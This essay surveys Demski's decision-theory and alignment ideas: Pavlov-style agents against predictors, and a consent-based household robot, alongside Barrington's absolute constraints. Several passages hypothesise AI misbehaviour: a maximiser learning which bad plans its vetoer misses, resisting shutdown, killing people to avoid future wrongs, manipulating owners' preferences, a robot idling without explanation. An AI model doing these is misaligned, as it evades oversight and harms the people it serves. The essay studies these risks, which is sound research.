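Demski thinks the handshake fails when one agent is much more powerful than the other. The standard example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that an agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second box always holds $1,000. In this version, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has done.

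The Alignment Forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, which builds on work by Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev, makes this precise. The agent searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on, and takes the first action it finds. It can trace the predictor's whole computation. If the box is full, it proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, it finds no proof of a larger amount, proves that taking both yields $1,000, and again takes both. The predictor has less computing power but stronger axioms, so it can prove all this in advance and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the two swap proof systems, the agent can no longer trace the computation but can prove that the predictor will be right, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

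In Demski's reading, such an agent treats any much less powerful player like a rock, taking its choice as a fixed fact, and defects. The weaker player foresees this and defects too, so only agents of similar intelligence can cooperate.

Demski hopes Pavlov-style agents could do better. A predictor, unlike a rock, makes things go badly for agents who predictably defect, so a Pavlov-style agent should be less likely to settle on defecting. He calls this argument "very hand-wavy" and would like to see a setting that demonstrates it.

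It is easy to construct a repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. An agent that keeps taking both boxes gets $1,000 a round, while an agent that keeps taking only one gets $1,000,000. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a content/discontent agent will almost always settle on taking one box. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also learn to do this, so the commenters' comparison of Pavlov with the law of effect holds in this game, although it fails in the prisoner's dilemma. A single encounter with a predictor that reads the agent's code is harder, and Demski's argument doesn't show how a Pavlov-style agent would handle it.

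For single encounters, Demski suggests that the agent predict its own action. It does what it predicted if it expects a good outcome, and tries to prove the prediction wrong if it expects a bad one. For example, an agent that predicts mutual defection would cooperate. Demski says only that this "doesn't seem obviously good" but might lead somewhere. Against a partner who always defects, no definite prediction can be correct, because an agent that predicts it will cooperate expects a payoff of 0 and so defects, while one that predicts it will defect expects 0.2 and so cooperates.

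A later construction by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer avoids the contradiction, as Oesterheld explains to Filan. In Oesterheld's earlier work, a program cooperated without running a simulation with a small probability, and otherwise simulated its opponent and copied the result. This is in effect tit-for-tat with simulated rounds. The program couldn't play Pavlov, because it would also have to simulate itself, and with two new simulations at every step, the number of simulations would grow without end. The newer programs pass the same list of random numbers to every simulation, so they all stop at the same step.

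A Pavlov program of this kind could defect in the innermost simulation and apply win-stay/lose-shift from there outwards. Two copies that share the same random numbers almost always cooperate, because both shift after the first mutual defection and then stay. The program always defects against the rock. Demski wanted both results, but a program that always defects would still earn about 0.5 against the Pavlov program, as a constant defector does against Pavlov in the repeated game.

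### Demski's later use of the idea

Demski returned to Pavlov a few months later, in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had argued that a theory of decisions must also explain how agents learn about the world, and was unsure how such agents could come to cooperate because they reason similarly. Demski offered the Pavlov-like strategy as a reason for hope, but admitted that it is exploitable and slow. He didn't know how to adapt it to agents that learn from analogous problems in logic, because such agents have no definite sequence of past rounds.

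Kosoy thought it more reasonable to expect good agents to reach a Nash equilibrium than the best joint outcome. Demski replied that an algorithm could at least reach good outcomes with others who use the same algorithm. Kosoy then asked how robust this cooperation would be, and what counts as the same algorithm. Shah and Marden's results are discouraging for the content/discontent rule, since one player can end up exploiting another who differs only in the value of b. Kosoy later moved towards Demski's position for a different reason, having become fairly confident that mutual cooperation is the only stable result in a certain model of patient players who react to each other's last move.

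The two also disagreed about Agent Simulates Predictor. Kosoy doubted it was a fair test, and joked about a "predictor" that is one line of code that defects, with a comment saying it does so only because it knows the other player will defect. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to deserve any attention. He suggested that an agent facing a better one could decide early in its deliberations, while the predictor could still follow them. Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched how an agent might learn to do it.

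In a 2021 comment under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski returned to the difficulty of telling agents from their surroundings, now as an engineering problem for real AI systems. He recommended Pavlov-like strategies, which he expected to be more robust because they don't need to identify other agents. These strategies avoid mistakes about who is an agent, but a player using one can't tell when it is being exploited. Shah and Marden list this inability to detect a player who deviates as one of two main weaknesses of completely uncoupled rules, and suggest letting players communicate or coordinate.

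## A robot that acts only on informed consent

The January post, *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, grew out of a conversation about a golem, an artificial creature, that suffers terribly and constantly but says it wants to keep living. Demski uses the golem to distinguish two kinds of utilitarian. A hedonic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, would kill it. A preference utilitarian, who wants others to get what they themselves value, would let it live. Demski's friend Andrew Forrester would also let it live, but because its life is nobody else's business, though one could still offer it a convenient means of suicide.

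A second golem shows how respecting autonomy differs from satisfying preferences. It hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it can't admit this to itself and believes it loves life. With enough thought it might discover the truth, but not for a long time. Killing it would end its suffering and give it what it really prefers, so both kinds of utilitarian have a reason to do it. Someone who respects its autonomy would refuse. They might talk to the golem about what it wants, but they wouldn't set out to convince it that it wants to die.

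An AI that was very good at value learning would often be in this position, because it would know some of people's preferences better than they did.

### The household robot

Demski imagines a robot that does nothing until it is confident that a person wants it to do something and understands the consequences. At first it just sits in its new owner's house, which breaks no rule because the owner put it there. It also has to watch the owner to infer consent. It starts out fairly sure that the owner agrees to being watched, because the packaging carried prominent warnings, and it may shut itself off if it concludes otherwise.

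The robot takes no commands until it is confident that the owner has read the whole instruction booklet. The booklet recommends first giving the robot permission to discuss what commands mean. It can then ask questions and warn the owner about likely consequences. Without this permission, it will often do nothing, without explaining why. The owner can also invite it to discuss how they might work together. It may then ask what the owner likes, dislikes and struggles with, and suggest ways to help.

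Even in that conversation, the robot doesn't pry. Questions about the owner's marriage or debts might be the quickest way to learn what the owner values, but someone who agreed to talk about household tasks would not expect them. Even asking whether a subject is off limits can be unwelcome, so the robot leaves some subjects alone until the owner brings them up. It must also be careful about what it infers from stray remarks. Demski is unsure whether the robot could gently encourage the owner to open up. People do this in ordinary conversation, so an owner might expect it, and a warning in the booklet could make sure the owner does.

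One commenter was reminded of cookie notices and user agreements that nobody reads. The booklet partly avoids this problem, since the robot waits for evidence that the owner has read it. But when the robot starts watching, its only evidence of consent is that someone bought it in packaging with a printed warning, which is about as much evidence as a website has.

### Cream in the coffee

Demski thinks that requiring explicit consent for everything is so impractical that it is almost meaningless, because the owner would have to approve every movement of the robot's arms. If the robot knows that the owner takes cream in coffee, it should simply add the cream. People can also agree to something without words, and a glance can be enough between those who know each other well. Saying yes is not always consent, since a person may say it under duress.

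Demski accepts that explicit consent makes misunderstandings much less likely, which is why people insist on it when the stakes are high. He suggests the robot could require more confidence before more important actions, so in practice it would need a clear yes for anything that mattered. Designers could also use very robust machine-learning methods, so that the robot is rarely confident by mistake.

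The robot would need to be very confident that its owner consents. A robot that is right 99% of the time, and relies on inferred consent a hundred times a day, will do about one thing a day that its owner didn't agree to. That is tolerable for cream but not for selling the car. To require more confidence before selling the car, the robot must already know that the car matters more, so it needs some knowledge of the owner's values before it can safely ask about them. Demski notes that measuring importance would raise further safety problems.

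### Bananas and hurricanes

Suppose the owner sends the robot out for bananas. Any walk to the shop disturbs the air slightly, and over time such disturbances change which hurricanes form and which cities they hit. The owner doesn't know this but has still given informed consent to the errand. Now suppose the robot picks its route and timing to set off a series of hurricanes that cause an economic collapse. Demski considers this a significant unexpected consequence, for which the robot would need separate consent.

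The same difficulty arises for impact measures, which try to estimate how much an action changes the world so that designers can penalise an AI for large side effects. A good measure should ignore the ordinary effect on the weather and penalise the engineered one. Informed consent requires a similar judgement about which changes are within the owner's expectations. Demski points out the connection but doesn't offer a formula for either.

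The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a problem similar to the banana problem. They argue that common non-consequentialist principles seem to require people to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro (2024) retells their argument in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. A trip to the shop can delay a stranger, change when a couple conceive, and so cause a different child to exist. The shopper has then partly caused every harm in the lives of that child and the child's descendants. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits count for much less than harms, the shopper should stay at home.

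D'Alessandro favours the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that the special objection to causing harm doesn't apply to behaviour that, as judged beforehand, raises nobody's risk of harm. This fits the banana errand well because, as far as anyone can tell in advance, only the engineered walk raises any city's risk of a hurricane.

The reply works less well for a robot that is very good at forecasting. Such a robot might foresee that its ordinary walk will spare one city and destroy another. By Demski's standard for impact measures, this might not count as an impact, because the overall damage stays about the same. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the *Alignment Newsletter*, read the consent rule as covering any outcome that the robot knows it will cause. On that reading, a robot with better forecasts could do less without asking.

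### How the robot would choose

Demski later admitted that the post had not really explained what made the robot non-consequentialist. In the comments, he said he had imagined it choosing at random from plans that the owner both expects and would like. The simplest way to make this precise is to multiply the two. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and the owner has asked for groceries:

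| Plan | How far the owner expects it | How much the owner would like it | Chance that the robot does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the usual shop | 0.7 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Order a delivery | 0.299 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Buy at half price from a wholesaler the owner has never heard of | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |

Unlike a robot that always chose the plan the owner would like best, the consent-based robot almost never goes to the wholesaler. Demski therefore thinks it may be a mild optimiser, a system that doesn't push its goal to extremes. It also can't search freely for clever plans, because even thinking about a subject may go beyond what the owner agreed to.

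For a similar reason, he thinks the robot could be corrigible, meaning it wouldn't resist correction or shutdown. It could resist only if the owner had understood and approved resistance as a consequence of some command, and an owner who asks for groceries hasn't approved that.

Rohin Shah worried that if designers added the consent rule to a robot that already had goals, the robot would look for the nearest plan that the rule failed to forbid, and that plan might be just as bad. Demski replied that the robot he had in mind would have no separate goals. When the owner asks for groceries, the robot works out which ways of behaving the owner is pointing to and follows one of them, rather than working out what end result the owner wants and searching for the best route to it. He conceded that the underlying learning system might itself develop goals, which Shah considered a problem for nearly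 every proposal.

Demski acknowledged that, under this answer, the robot seems unable to help with anything the owner doesn't already know how to do. For example, an owner with no idea how to start a tax return has no expectations about how the robot should start one. Demski hoped there was some way to distinguish harmless cases like this from cases like a robot using nanotechnology to fetch the groceries, but he didn't have one.

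The booklet is a partial solution. If the owner has invited suggestions, the robot can explain the tax form or mention the wholesaler, and the owner will know what to expect. This works for plans the owner can understand once they are explained, but not for more complicated ones, where a very capable machine would be most useful.

### Would a good value learner do this anyway?

The first critic in the comments doubted that autonomy needed special treatment, because an AI that learns people's values will respect their autonomy if they value it. If they don't, there seems to be no reason to impose it on them.

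Demski answered that the same argument would count against corrigibility. A perfect value learner would accept correction whenever people really wanted it to, but designers want corrigibility in case the value learning goes wrong. Respect for autonomy is a similar safeguard. It protects against requests that go wrong when carried out literally, because people must understand what they are asking for. It also protects against an AI that makes people easier to satisfy by changing what they want, since this usually involves fooling them, which violates their autonomy even if they end up satisfied.

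The critic thought that people want corrigibility only as a means to other things but probably value autonomy for itself. But the critic accepted that designers could also use autonomy as a safeguard, and noted that the proposal shared several problems with other attempts to build AI without goals.

A robot that requires informed consent still faces the hardest part of value learning. To know that a person consents, it must infer what the person believes and wants from behaviour that is often irrational. Demski expected to meet essentially all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, and possibly more. He hoped to use the same knowledge differently, so that the resulting system would be less of a ruthless maximiser. People would keep the ability to decide, and could still choose later to let a machine pursue their values without restraint.

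Rohin Shah was more hopeful about the learning problem. Human values are complex, and an AI that learns them slightly wrong can behave very badly. He thought consent seemed simpler to learn, so an AI that learned it reasonably well would probably behave well, though not as well as possible. The example of the confused golem supports this up to a point. A robot that respects the golem's autonomy needs to know only that the golem hasn't agreed to die, whereas a value learner has to discover what the golem secretly prefers. But the grocery table needs a column for what the owner would like, and filling it in requires a small amount of value learning.

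He also saw a disadvantage compared with corrigibility. A somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more corrigible, because the people it is helping would prefer that. A robot that is somewhat good at respecting consent has no similar tendency to improve. If it wrongly believes that silence means yes, it will keep acting on silence, because its rule gives it no reason to look for the mistake.

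### Those who cannot consent

People take sick animals to the vet against their protests and change babies' nappies without asking. Demski suggests that other principles may apply to beings who can't give informed consent, but sees an awkward consequence for adults, who also can't understand some of the things a powerful machine could do. If inability to consent lets the robot do what it thinks best for a dog, it might let the robot do the same to its owner on those matters.

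He also has no good answer for actions that affect people besides the owner. The robot can't get consent from all of humanity, so it might ask only the people an action affects. But an action that affected the whole future would then seem to need everyone's consent.

Consent is even harder to apply to future people. Some philosophers hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on anyone without their consent. D'Alessandro explains that a few of them conclude that having children is wrong, since every life contains serious harm and nobody can agree to be born. People who never exist have no rights to violate. A powerful AI that accepted this reasoning might expect its users to use it to create vast numbers of new people. To minimize its own future wrongs, it might disable or kill the people alive now. If its principles ruled that out, it might persuade humanity to stop having children.

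Demski's robot would not do any of this on its own initiative, because no owner has asked for it. D'Alessandro's danger comes from an AI that tries to minimise violations, whereas the robot only refrains from committing them. A milder version of the problem remains, because a robot that needed consent from everyone affected would have to refuse to drive a couple to a fertility clinic.

Ramana Kumar discusses a related problem in *Consent across power differentials* (2024). Kumar thinks consent remains a hard problem even when the stronger party sincerely wants to respect the weaker one's autonomy. People usually worry about cases where the stronger party is selfish or corrupt, as in colonisation or advertising. The household robot has Kumar's problem whenever it explains something, because if it can predict how its owner will react to each possible explanation, it partly chooses the owner's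 answer when it chooses its words.

### Absolute constraints

Some later writers defend a different form of non-consequentialist AI, which pursues goals but will never do certain things to achieve them. Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) gives an argument much like Demski's case for a safeguard. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that an AI will wrongly want to kill millions of people, and one in a million that people would, on reflection, want it to. If the AI does want this, it is about ten thousand times as likely to be wrong as right. A flat prohibition will therefore almost always improve its behaviour.

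Barrington also thinks such constraints make corrigibility easier. Earlier proposals relied on making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, which is very hard to achieve. With these constraints, an AI can prefer that nobody presses the button, as long as it has a duty not to interfere with anyone pressing it and a duty to shut down if they do.

Absolute rules have trouble with risk. As D'Alessandro points out, almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that refused all such risks could hardly act. Any fixed threshold for acceptable risk would be arbitrary. The rule also gives no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone.

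Barrington's solution is for the AI to work out how badly each action can be expected to violate its duties, round the result, and compare benefits only between actions with equal rounded results. Suppose it counts expected deaths and rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person comes to 0.01, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1% risk of killing a hundred people comes to 1, and no benefit can outweigh that if a harmless option is available. But a hundred separate 1% risks of killing one person would each round to zero, although together they carry a 63% chance of killing someone. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI uses up its allowance of risk. The household robot would need something similar for its hundred daily guesses about consent.

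An AI that follows this rule violates a standard principle of rational choice. For example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew the next chamber was loaded, his duty not to kill would forbid firing. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to fire. But because he doesn't know, the risk of killing Amber is rounded to zero, and under the rule he should fire.

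Some alignment researchers argue that advanced AI will learn to abandon rules like this, because following them can leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. Barrington replies that designers can train an AI on the risks it takes as well as on its results, so that dropping the rule never increases its reward. For example, the AI would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers.

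In another of Barrington's designs, a maximiser proposes actions and a vetoer blocks any with unacceptable risks. The maximiser learns to avoid plans that the vetoer will block, but it has the same reason to learn which bad plans the vetoer misses. Rohin Shah feared this would happen if a consent rule were added to a robot with goals. Barrington acknowledges that the AI will look for loopholes, so designers must specify its duties precisely and train it to follow them. Demski's version has no maximiser, but nobody has shown that such a robot could do much.

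### Passing the rule on

Another problem came up in a 2025 debate on LessWrong. An AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want the same, because they will help bring it about, but one that merely objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on its objection. One participant compared this to disgust at picking up insects, since someone who feels it may be happy to hire a person who doesn't. Non-consequentialist preferences would need some extra mechanism to survive when an AI builds a successor or modifies itself.

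Another participant thought integrity was a better comparison. An honest and loyal person whose employer asked for an honest successor would try to build one or admit they were unwilling. This participant also doubted that anyone could sincerely hold a principle and not want to pass it on, since a person's future self is a kind of successor. The first participant agreed that these additional motives would be enough, but said that nobody knows how to build them into an AI so that they last as it becomes more intelligent and gains new options.

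The household robot couldn't build a successor in secret, because it would need its owner's consent. But if the owner asked for a more capable robot, the new robot would follow the consent rule only if the owner wanted it to and understood what would happen if it didn't.

### Asking before important decisions

Few people have developed Demski's proposal directly. In March 2026, the Alignment Forum's page on consent listed only three posts, including his and Kumar's. The broader idea has more support. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that much of the safety gained by controlling an AI's motives will depend more on something like virtue or duty than on the AI sharing people's long-term aims. It adds that the AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to go rogue. The essay concedes that this leaves some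 standard objections unanswered.

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman makes the more practical proposal that sufficiently capable systems limit their own autonomy by asking a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". This keeps Demski's requirement that consent be informed and makes the consent explicit when the stakes are high, while letting the AI make minor decisions, such as adding cream, without asking. It depends on the AI recognising which decisions are important, and on people having the time and ability to understand them.
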